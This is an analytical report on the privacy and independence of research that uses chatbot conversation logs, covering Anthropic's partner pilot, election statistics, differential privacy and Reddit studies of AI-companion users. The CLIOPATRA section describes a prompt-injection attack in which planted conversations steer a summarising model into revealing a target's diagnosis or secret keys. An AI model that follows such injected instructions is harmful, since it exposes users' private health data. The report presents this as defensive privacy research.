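The Stanford results appear in full in a paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They had Claude sort tasks by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of those conversations rated high-stakes. People also worked harder when more was at risk. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, while the share of users who accepted Claude's output unchanged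 fell from 21% to 13%. About half of all conversations hit some obstacle, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. A survey could hardly have measured these details, because few people remember how many times they rephrased a question.

Some of the headline figures are easy to misread because they leave out part of the conversations. In its announcement, Anthropic says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. Shao and colleagues found that 56% did, but they excluded the 34% of conversations that had no task they could rate. The share of all conversations is about 37%. They also found that Claude teaches in 67% of conversations, but this excludes those in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. With those included, the figure is 47%.

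The labels are also uncertain. For each question, the Stanford team compared their own labels with Claude's on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until the labels matched on all ten. Because the team had fitted the wording to those ten conversations, the final match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on others. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude chats they were studying. According to Anthropic, some of the partners' questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

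This problem is harder in the Oxford study because Claude judged both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same transcript. Part of the link between them could therefore come from how Claude reads conversations. Even if the link is real, it could run in either direction, since cheerful users may draw warmer replies. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

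METR compared the time people took on tasks with Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. It checked such estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. But correlation is not enough to establish how much time was saved. If Claude overestimated every task by half, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true times, but the savings would look too large. The comparison between older and newer models is more reliable, provided the bias is about the same for both.

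### Consent, review and payment

All the conversations came from individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out its business customers. For METR's sample, it included only people who had opted in to let it use their data to improve its models. Agreeing to that is not the same as agreeing to a study by METR. The setting was also on by default, so some people may have "opted in" by leaving it alone.

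Anthropic describes no such condition for the two Claude.ai samples, and it doesn't describe asking those users or notifying them individually. At most, they had a general notice on the help page, which says that Anthropic may share aggregate insights "with external audiences or with the public" but doesn't mention studies that outsiders design. A specific notice might have mattered to users, since respondents to the survey by Tran and colleagues rated being told almost as highly as being asked.

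Before each full run, the partners tested their questions on WildChat, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the tool on its own servers. Before sharing the results, its staff read every summary written from open-ended answers and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. The altered or removed summaries covered 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share.

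Accounts of what Anthropic withheld differ slightly. The company says it shared most of the summaries describing misuse and withheld only those describing how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues write that the company removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Outsiders could use the Stanford data to study misuse of Claude if Anthropic's account is correct, but most of that evidence would be missing if the Stanford account is.

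The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and draft a write-up. Their contracts let Anthropic review the drafts on four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described the tool's methods. It paid for all the runs and gave partners credits for their trials if needed. A grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) supported the SALT Lab's work.

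### The outside privacy audit

Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the data before publication. The team received the summaries, a list of the harms to look for and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It had two weeks to try to identify a user or cause another of the harms, such as learning a sensitive fact about a small, recognisable group or exposing an organisation's private plans.

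The list was demanding in some ways. The assumed attacker had public records, social media and the most capable AI models, and could succeed without narrowing the candidates to one person. Anthropic's example is that narrowing a group of people who want to end a relationship to twenty real candidates would be more serious than doing the same for people who like swimming. By that standard, the man would have some protection even if nobody could tell which of the twenty he was.

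The Imperial team did not identify anyone and found none of the listed harms. However, it linked one summary to a popular open-source software project, because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and change how the tool writes summaries.

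The result is good evidence that a competent outsider could not easily identify people from these files. It is weaker evidence about a patient attacker, or about harms that Anthropic left off the list. The audit also covered only what the company published. The man might reasonably worry more about Anthropic's internal use of the tool and the security of the servers that hold the full conversations, both of which Anthropic excluded from the audit.

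### How independent the studies were

The partners wrote the research questions, and this was where the pilot came closest to independent scrutiny. Anthropic describes its own help as technical and says it did not steer the studies towards flattering results.

The researchers interpreted the results, but Anthropic's model, Claude, labelled every conversation, and outsiders could not check the labels against the chats. This does not necessarily favour the company. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate problems, so a summary may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using such summaries to measure how common a harm is, although that is often what the public most wants to know.

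Of Anthropic's rights over publication, the right to review accuracy is the most open to abuse, because a company could call an unwelcome interpretation inaccurate. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so. It has also gone well beyond OpenAI's arrangement with MIT by publishing the data that its partners received, so other researchers can dispute the partners' conclusions.

Anthropic still decides who gets access and whether there will be another round. A group that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid hostile questions, even without pressure from anyone. None of the three studies set out to test a safety claim by the company or to count users in crisis. The privacy rules would also have prevented researchers from answering some important questions. Each study drew a separate sample, and Anthropic does not currently support research that follows the same people over time. Outsiders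 therefore could not track users as OpenAI did, or find out whether someone who relies on Claude for company becomes lonelier.

### Election conversations

Political conversations are a harder test, because people have reason to keep their opinions private and others have reason to want to know them. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes a July 2026 New York Times report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. These voters shared with a company the choices that a secret ballot keeps private.

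In October 2026, about three weeks before the US midterm elections, Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives these shares of US conversations on Claude.ai:

- 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.
- 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.
- About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.
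- About 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

If the last two shares are simple proportions of the sample, about 25 conversations included requests for voting advice and about five broke the rules. Five is too few for a reliable rate, since chance alone could easily have produced two or ten. If the 25 had formed their own group, the tool would have dropped it for falling below the example threshold of 50 chats. A count reveals much less than a summary, but these counts come from only a handful of people's political conversations.

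Interest rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the election-related share peaked at just over 1% of use across all the company's products before the 2024 election.

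These totals identify nobody, but to produce them, software had to examine each sampled conversation and classify it as political or not, and in some cases detect whether the user wanted help choosing a candidate. The GDPR treats political opinions as a special category of personal data, and a request for help with a ballot measure on abortion may well reveal one. Publishing only totals protects users' privacy from the report's readers, but not from the company that labeled the conversations.

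Anthropic has used similar labels for enforcement. Tamkin and colleagues describe how, before the 2024 election, Claude picked out conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, and the tool grouped them. Enforcement staff reviewed the groups, read some conversations and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which the company's rules prohibited. A volunteer who asked Claude to draft a leaflet could have lost their account. The company had a legitimate reason to look for election interference, but it was also systematically sorting political speech, with consequences for the speakers.

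The public has a strong interest in the same records. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Voters often know little about these choices, so a chatbot's advice could carry more weight. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of other aggregate data Anthropic has released, also concludes that people mostly seek information rather than recommendations. This corroboration is limited because Anthropic produced that data too.

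Neither analysis can establish whether Claude's answers favoured one side, because both describe what users asked for. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, and the three outside groups did not study elections. Reading the voters' conversations would be a poor way to find out, because they are among the most sensitive the company holds. Researchers could instead ask Claude about the same contests themselves and compare its answers. They would need Anthropic's records only for a count of how many voters had asked.

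## Whether summaries of many conversations protect individuals

Companies that publish summaries and totals instead of conversations rely on aggregation, the idea that a statement about many people reveals little about any one of them. Anthropic drops small groups from its tool's results because a rare topic might be specific to one person. Readers can still sometimes work out what a company has left out. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The tool hides the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or small group.

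Subtraction like this uses only the published figures. An attacker might learn much more by adding conversations to the data before the company summarises it.

### Extracting a diagnosis from a summary

*CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, tested such an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's tool. The researchers could build the copy because Anthropic had published the tool's prompts. They did not attack the live system or target real patients. They took 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and added an invented medical chat, in which someone gave a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn which of 47 diseases the patient had. The team repeated the test for 100 invented patients.

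The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the tool groups them together. The planted text also contains instructions that the tool's language model may follow by mistake, a technique called prompt injection. The minimum group size gives no protection because the target is the only real person in the group. If the attack works, the published summary describes the target's illness.

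The attack worked best against a copy of Anthropic's tool that ran on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 patients and was wrong only once. When the copy ran on Claude models, as Anthropic's own tool does, the attacker named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. A language model guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for only four of those 17.

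The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. The table shows the results with Claude models when the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one.

| Conversations analysed | Patients whose disease the attacker extracted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

In a larger dataset, the target's chat is more likely to be grouped with other people's chats than with the planted ones. Anthropic's outside partners used samples of about 250,000, so the success rate there would probably be lower still. The last figure is imprecise because it represents only two patients out of 100, but the attacker was right about both. *CLIOPATRA* argues that a privacy claim must hold for unusual people as well as for the average user, and by that standard two clear failures matter.

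When the team ran the tool's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, it approved all of them and gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that the symptoms were common. Those reasons are reassuring only if the reader is a stranger, and this attacker already knew whom to look for. In a separate test, the attack recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 invented programming chats, although the chats included a request that the key appear unchanged, which made the attack easier.

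### How realistic the attack is

When the team reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to the tool. In the appendix to its August 2026 pilot, Anthropic called planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight group, and get past automated and human review.

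Random sampling is the best of these defences. Suppose Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million (an invented total). The target's conversation would have a one-in-400 chance of being sampled, so the attack would usually fail even if everything else worked. The attacker would also have to plant about 400 conversations for each one that reached the sample.

The other defences are weaker. An attacker could easily have guessed that Anthropic would study election conversations shortly before the 2026 midterms. Human review might not catch the attack, because the *CLIOPATRA* team built a version of it that produces harmless-looking summaries. With Claude models, this version worked for 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the original. However, the team judged how well the summaries were disguised by counting the personal details in them rather than by showing them to reviewers.

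*CLIOPATRA* also objects that the attackers in Imperial College London's privacy audit worked only from published material. But Anthropic's partners now know a study's design in advance, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations. Anthropic replies that a malicious question would show up in the trial run on WildChat. That reply addresses a partner who asks a malicious question, but not one who tells somebody else about the study.

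An attack like this is unlikely to be worth the effort against most users. It is more plausible against a politician or a dissident, whose enemies may have the money and patience to try repeatedly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have tools with similar designs, but *CLIOPATRA* did not test them because the companies have published too little about how the tools work. The paper argues that OpenAI's fixed labels make it hard to extract free text, but that fake accounts could push a small group over the company's 100-user minimum.

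Peter Kairouz, one of the three *CLIOPATRA* researchers, works at Google and helped design Urania, a rival to Anthropic's tool. His involvement does not cast doubt on the measurements, but it is relevant to the paper's conclusion that only formal guarantees are enough.

### Names and contact details

Summaries can also leak personal details without any attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped and summarised them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, those for 50 of the 52 groups containing planted strings leaked at least one. After Mehta suppressed groups of fewer than 25 conversations and filtered out text resembling contact details, no planted strings leaked.

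That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mehta wrote the filter to recognise the kinds of string he had planted. The filter would miss a phrase like "the surveyor whose wife works at the same firm". The test is also weak evidence about Anthropic's tool, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them. It does show that quoting conversations is dangerous even when the groups are large. The safeguards reduced what could be published, from 54 groups to 32.

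Paraphrasing protects individuals only if the language model recognises what to leave out. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, mineral or other thing, such as "Albanir", a rare Brazilian name similar to "Albania". The 12 language models they tested typically recognised these as human names 20 to 40 percentage points less often than popular American names.

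Pham and colleagues also ran the prompts from Anthropic's tool on short texts that contained these names. The unusual names appeared in 3.9% of the resulting descriptions of individual conversations. When the user had also asked the chatbot to keep the name unchanged, an ordinary request when editing a letter, the figure rose to 18.2%. Popular names leaked in about 7.6% of cases with or without the request, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places. People with unusual names were therefore less protected than people with popular names only when their chats contained this request. They may well be members of minorities, and they have no way to know that their names put them at greater risk.

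A name in one conversation's description may not reach the public, because the tool then summarises many descriptions together. But each layer of protection depends on a language model detecting identifying details, and the layers can miss the same detail. When an unusual name leaked because of the user's instruction, the privacy check failed to lower its score about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for popular names.

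### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not rely on a language model noticing anything. It works by adding random noise to results, in an amount that mathematically limits what they can reveal. The definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular conversation and the other does not. In the form given by Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, an analysis M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of possible results S:

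Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much including one conversation can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, including the conversation can raise that probability by at most about 11%. With ε = 1, the probability can rise to about 2.7 times what it would otherwise be. The parameter δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and researchers typically set it at around one in 100,000 or lower.

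A count is the simplest case. Suppose 25 conversations in a dataset mention a numb hand, including the one from the man whose marriage is ending. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number, which is usually close to zero and can be negative. With ε = 0.5, the chance that it publishes "27" is 9.0% if the man's chat is in the data and 5.5% if it is not. The ratio between these chances is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the most the definition allows. Someone who reads "27" therefore learns very little about whether he was included. The published count is still within 6 of the true count about 96% of the time.

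The guarantee holds whatever else is in the dataset. An attacker who planted 1,000 conversations could subtract them from the total, but the noise would still hide the man's. The guarantee also covers anything anyone later does with the noisy result without going back to the original data. But the privacy budgets of separate analyses add up, so two analyses of the same conversations with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1. A company that keeps answering questions must therefore either add more noise to each answer or accept weaker protection.

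Most of this work protects single conversations rather than users. If the man had 20 chats about his hand and his divorce, the limit for all of them together would be 20 times as high. With ε = 0.5 per conversation, his total ε would be 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The published results could then reveal that somebody like him had used the chatbot, even though each chat was reasonably protected on its own.

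*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects all of a user's conversations together by capping how much each user can contribute to a total. The noise added to the total must grow with the cap, so a cap of ten conversations per user requires ten times as much noise as a cap of one. A low cap reduces the noise but undercounts the heaviest users. This would be a serious loss in research on emotional reliance, since OpenAI found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT.

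### Google's Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a Google tool that produces summaries like Anthropic's with differential privacy at every stage:

1. The tool groups similar conversations, as Anthropic's does, but adds noise when it places the centre of each group, so that no single conversation can move it far.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups that fall below a minimum.
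3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
4. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The man's chat might add one vote each for "divorce", "doctor" and "lawyer". If the list does not contain his wife's name, the name cannot appear in the keywords. The list could itself leak private information, so the tool either builds it from public conversations or uses differential privacy to choose the words. Instructions planted in a conversation can have little effect, because each conversation can change at most five votes.

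*CLIOPATRA* tested its attack on a version of Urania made deliberately vulnerable by using the names of diseases as keywords. With Claude models and a privacy budget of ε = 25, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's tool. With ε = 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. Budgets this large give almost no formal protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise gave more protection than is formally guaranteed. The attack should do worse under the smaller budgets that a company ought to use.

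Smaller budgets make the summaries less useful. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics that a non-private tool found also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total budget in this table is the sum of the parts they report.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
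| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The "high privacy" setting loses most topics, even though it still lets one conversation change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148 (e^5). The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the grouping step, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise increases. They could not tell which topics had disappeared, so outsiders could not judge whether the losses were trivial or included the most serious problems.

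Google's other evidence is mixed. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, stress that language models sometimes preferred Urania's summaries to those from a simplified version of Anthropic's approach, by up to 70% to 30%. But when a model scored each set separately for how well it described the conversations, Liu and colleagues found that both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Knop and Liu also tested whether an attack could detect that a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified version. The difference is small, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that a stronger attack can be far more effective against a tool without formal protection.

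Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. The total privacy budget (ε) was at most 0.04, with δ = 0, which is far stricter than any setting in the table. Even for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the combined ε would be at most 0.8.

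Random sampling probably explains part of this. If each conversation has a 1% chance of entering the sample, an analysis with ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 0.017 for the whole pool, as long as nobody knows whose conversations were sampled. The study reported about 800 groups, from cake photography to floor plans, and found that nearly 80% of conversations about social and viral images involved people. However, Tucker-Ray and colleagues say the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

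The study shows that researchers can usefully describe popular activities while strongly protecting privacy, but it was poorly suited to finding harm. For recreational images, the researchers kept only the groups that matched trends they already knew about from the press, social media and blogs. They also dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations. The study doesn't show, for example, how often people used Gemini to make humiliating pictures of a classmate.

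### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose that in 0.01% of its conversations, a chatbot tells someone with stroke symptoms that they can safely wait. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, this happens 10,000 times, and a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 cases. A tool that deletes groups smaller than 50 would remove all 25 from the published results, even if it had sorted them perfectly into one group. Anthropic's tool merges some small groups instead, so the 25 might end up in a large group about general health, whose published two-sentence summary would probably not mention them.

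A company that follows its own privacy rules can therefore hide a rare harm without meaning to. It can also set stricter rules than users' privacy requires, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum group sizes would make both problems more likely.

The simplest remedy is a larger sample. A sample of 750,000 would contain about 75 cases, almost certainly enough to meet the minimum of 50 if the tool grouped them together. But software would examine the conversations of up to three times as many people to find a problem that affects very few of them. If the minimum were raised to 500, the company would need about 5 million conversations for even a 50% chance of the group appearing.

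Researchers need fewer conversations if they know which harm to look for. A classifier can check each conversation for that harm, and the company can publish the total with noise added, without any summary. Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended groups for measuring how common something is. Razeghi adds that groups change from one dataset to the next, while a fixed definition lets researchers compare results over time. The table shows what a company might publish if the true count were 25.

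| What the budget covers | Total ε | Likely published count (about 95% of the time or more) |
|---|---|---|
| One question, protecting each conversation | 1 | 22 to 28 |
| One question, protecting each conversation | 0.5 | 19 to 31 |
| Ten overlapping questions, protecting each conversation | 1 | −5 to 55 |
| One question, protecting each user, with up to ten conversations counted | 1 | −5 to 55 |

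For a single question, the count is accurate enough to show that the harm exists. If researchers ask ten questions, or protect all of a user's conversations together, the count becomes useless unless they also enlarge the sample. The noise depends on the privacy budget and the cap on contributions, not on sample size, so a count of 250 from 2.5 million conversations would still be accurate to within about 30.

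As with OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, false alarms may matter more than the noise. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would add about 250 false alarms to the 25 real cases. Checking for false alarms would again mean reading sensitive chats. The company would also have to label individual conversations for a specific danger, at least briefly.

Targeted counts cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues try to address this with a tool that finds common categories in the data, then uses a language model to suggest others that the noise may have hidden. Their method was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than earlier private methods at answering factual questions about WildChat. But the model bases its suggestions on general knowledge, so it is more likely to suggest a category for bad medical advice than one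 for a failure specific to one new chatbot.

Another option is to search a much larger pool for conversations about medical symptoms and then group only those. If 2% of conversations mentioned symptoms, screening 12.5 million of them would yield 250,000, including about 1,250 cases of the bad stroke advice. That is enough for the tool to form several groups and describe how the advice went wrong. But everyone in the collection would have told the chatbot about a symptom, so merely learning that the man's chat was in it would reveal something about his health.

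## Research on Reddit communities of people with AI companions

Researchers who cannot get a chatbot company's records can still read what its users write in public. Many use Reddit, a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, where people usually post under invented usernames. Some subreddits are for people with AI companions, chatbots they treat as a friend, partner or confidant. Chatbot companies do not control what outside researchers ask or publish about these forums, so this work is more independent than the studies of ChatGPT and Claude logs. It can also be more intrusive, because anyone who studies a subreddit reads people's own words and can print them, whereas Anthropic's outside partners saw only summaries of conversations.

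### The MIT study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is an adults-only subreddit for people in relationships with chatbots. In September 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members, a team at the MIT Media Lab published the first large computational analysis of it. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, collected 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025 through Reddit's official interface for software. The interface gave them only top-ranked posts, so they missed many less popular ones. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, later gathered 4,160 posts from the same subreddit, from its start in August 2024 to October 2025.

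To find common topics, the MIT team grouped and summarised the posts with a method that follows Anthropic's Clio, and the researchers checked the summaries. They also had Claude label each post on 19 points, including how the relationship began, what benefits and harms the writer mentioned, and how much risk the writer seemed to face. When they repeated the labelling with a small OpenAI model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several answers, about half of the answers chosen by either model were chosen by both. The researchers don't report having people check these labels, so the percentages are rough.

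| What the post mentioned | Share of 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another OpenAI system as the companion | 36.7% |
| A clear net benefit to the writer's life | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| A relationship that began unintentionally | 10.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| A relationship that the writer had sought out | 6.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
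| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| A clear net harm to the writer's life | 3.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

These are shares of posts, not of people, and many posts don't mention a given subject. The 71.0% that mention no harm may include posts by people who had suffered harm but were writing about something else. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also write that 72.1% of users are single, but that figure includes everyone who mentioned no partner. The ranking may also skew the results, because members vote on posts, and a community that welcomes happy accounts of AI relationships may give unhappy ones fewer votes.

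Far more posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT than with Replika (1.6%) or Character.AI (2.6%), although users of those two services have their own subreddits. A survey of companion-app users would have missed this, one of the main findings. Most relationships that formed unintentionally began while the person was using the chatbot for a practical task. About 17% of posts were about coping with changes to a chatbot's model, and some members described grief after OpenAI moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

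In their ethics statement, Pataranutaporn and colleagues say they followed the American Psychological Association's guidelines for internet research. They argue that Reddit users know others can see their posts, that usernames protect their identities, and that "public subreddits carry no privacy expectations". They concede that members may not have expected academics to study them, and say they took a non-judgemental approach meant to benefit the community. They do not mention an ethics board, consent or any contact with the volunteers who moderate the subreddit.

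Leaving out usernames gives people only limited protection, because the researchers quoted dozens of posts word for word. Anyone can type a quoted sentence into a search engine and may well find the original post, with its author's username. The paper also contains a screenshot of a parent's post about telling their children. The team plans to release an anonymised dataset once a journal or conference accepts the paper. If that dataset includes the text of the posts, people will be able to search for them in the same way.

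One quoted passage is from the moderators, who were objecting to someone's unapproved outreach. They said it undermined the safety they had built. The researchers use the passage to illustrate how the community protects itself from intrusion, but do not discuss whether the moderators might also have objected to the study. Neither moderators nor members appear to have published a response to the study. They may have approved of it, missed it or preferred not to draw more attention to themselves.

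### Public posts meant for peers

The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025) quotes the subreddit's description of itself as "a restricted community", which on Reddit means that anyone can read the posts but only approved users can write them. Members therefore know that strangers can read their posts, but they are writing for people in the same position. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 28.5% of posts sought validation from other members. Similarly, people who discuss a divorce in a café know they may be overheard, but they don't expect a transcript to appear in a newspaper. Nissenbaum's objection to "public is public" also applies here.

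Exposure can harm these people more than it harms most Reddit users. Many hide the relationship from their families and friends, and O'Farrell's *Saving My AI Boyfriend* describes web pages devoted to mocking people with AI companions. Publicity brings both supporters and abusers. Some members found the subreddit through press coverage or hostile posts elsewhere on Reddit and were relieved to meet people like themselves, but another complained that harassment was driving people out.

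This attention began before the MIT study. According to metmerthe's *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI* (2025), the subreddit's membership almost doubled to 15,000 within a few days around the beginning of August 2025, weeks before the study appeared. But the study gave journalists intimate quotations that were easy to reuse. Williams's *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot* covered the study for MIT Technology Review and named the subreddit. The technology news site TechBriefly, in *MIT researchers study human-AI romantic bonds via r/MyBoyfriendIsAI* (2025), reprinted the remark that the parent had written for the forum about how the children had reacted.

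A username can also connect a person's posts across Reddit. *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship* (2026) examines how the subreddit's participants behave in other online communities. Suppose the man with the numb hand posts about an AI companion under a username he once used to ask about surveying jobs in his town. Neither post names him, but his wife could recognise him from the two together.

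### How studies in 2026 protected members

Four studies show how widely research practice varies. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users with descriptions of the characters people create there. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared what teenagers and parents write about young people's use of companions. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) counted how often people in companion subreddits discuss their own relationships. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), at Nokia Bell Labs, looked for signs of addiction in seven subreddits, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

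| | Kieserman and colleagues | Berkane and colleagues | Fabes | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Exempt from full review | Approval from an ethics board | Exempt from full review | No mention in the ethics statement |
| Consent from authors | No; they considered it unfeasible | No; they considered it impracticable | No mention | No mention |
| Names of subreddits in the paper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
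| Quotations | Rephrased | Paraphrased | Almost none | No mention of rewording |
| Deleted posts | Reddit's research service removes them | Team dropped posts marked as deleted | No mention | No mention |
| Data release | Character descriptions on request; no stated plan for Reddit posts | Post identifiers and code, without text or labels | No mention | Plan to release anonymised posts with labels, including signs of addiction |

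None of the four teams reports asking the Reddit users for permission to study their posts. Berkane and colleagues explain that this would have meant contacting a great many people, often minors, about sensitive things those people had disclosed. That is a fair argument against seeking individual consent, but the other safeguards matter more without it. An exemption from full review is weak evidence that a study is safe, because US rules largely exempt public data even when the people it describes are vulnerable.

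Kieserman and colleagues did the most to hide their sources. One of their subreddits was a small community of people who consider themselves addicted, and the team feared that readers could identify its members. It therefore combined their posts with posts about addiction from the other subreddits, for a total of 830. Because the sources are hidden, other researchers cannot collect the same sample or judge whether the team chose its subreddits well.

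Naming a large, general forum is less risky than naming an obscure one. Berkane and colleagues searched 3.2 million posts from eight subreddits, including r/teenagers, which is too big for its name to point to anyone in particular. Automated tools now make obscure forums easier to find. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) built a program that searches Reddit for communities where people disclose romances with AI. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of teenagers, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used a discovery tool and listed all 260 communities they selected. Such a list helps other researchers check the sample, but someone looking for people to mock could also use it.

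### Deleted posts

Deleting a post is a fairly clear sign that the person who wrote it no longer wants strangers to read it. Whether researchers respect that wish depends partly on where they get their data. Kieserman and colleagues used a service that Reddit runs for researchers, which removes deleted posts and comments. The service also withheld the most recent seven months of posts. That delay gives people time to change their minds, but researchers would miss a crisis that is still going on.

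The other three teams in the table used independent archives. Fabes used PullPush, while the teams led by Berkane and Agarwal used Arctic Shift, which offers bulk copies of old Reddit posts. If an archive copies a post before its author deletes it, the text may remain there unless someone removes it. Berkane and colleagues dropped posts marked as deleted, but this catches only the deletions that the archive has recorded.

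Agarwal and colleagues compared Arctic Shift's data with 1,000 recent posts from each subreddit on Reddit itself and found a complete match. This is good evidence that the archive is accurate for recent posts but weak evidence about deletions, because people may delete a post months or years later, such as when a relationship ends or a new employer searches for them online.

Researchers could check whether each post they collected is still on Reddit, just before analysing it and again before publishing, and drop any that are no longer there. They would lose some of the posts that people came to regret, which may be among the most revealing.

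### Post identifiers and replication

Every Reddit post has an identifier, a short string of letters and digits in its web address. With a list of identifiers, another team can collect the same posts, label them independently and check whether the findings hold, without anyone circulating copies of the text. A team that collects the posts from Reddit will not get the text of any that users have since deleted. Berkane and colleagues therefore released the identifiers of their 1,628 posts.

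But anyone can use an identifier to find the post, which normally shows the author's username, and then use the username to find the author's other posts. The list also makes paraphrasing less protective. Someone who wants to trace a paraphrased remark now has to search only 1,628 posts instead of all of Reddit, and a language model could probably find the closest match within minutes.

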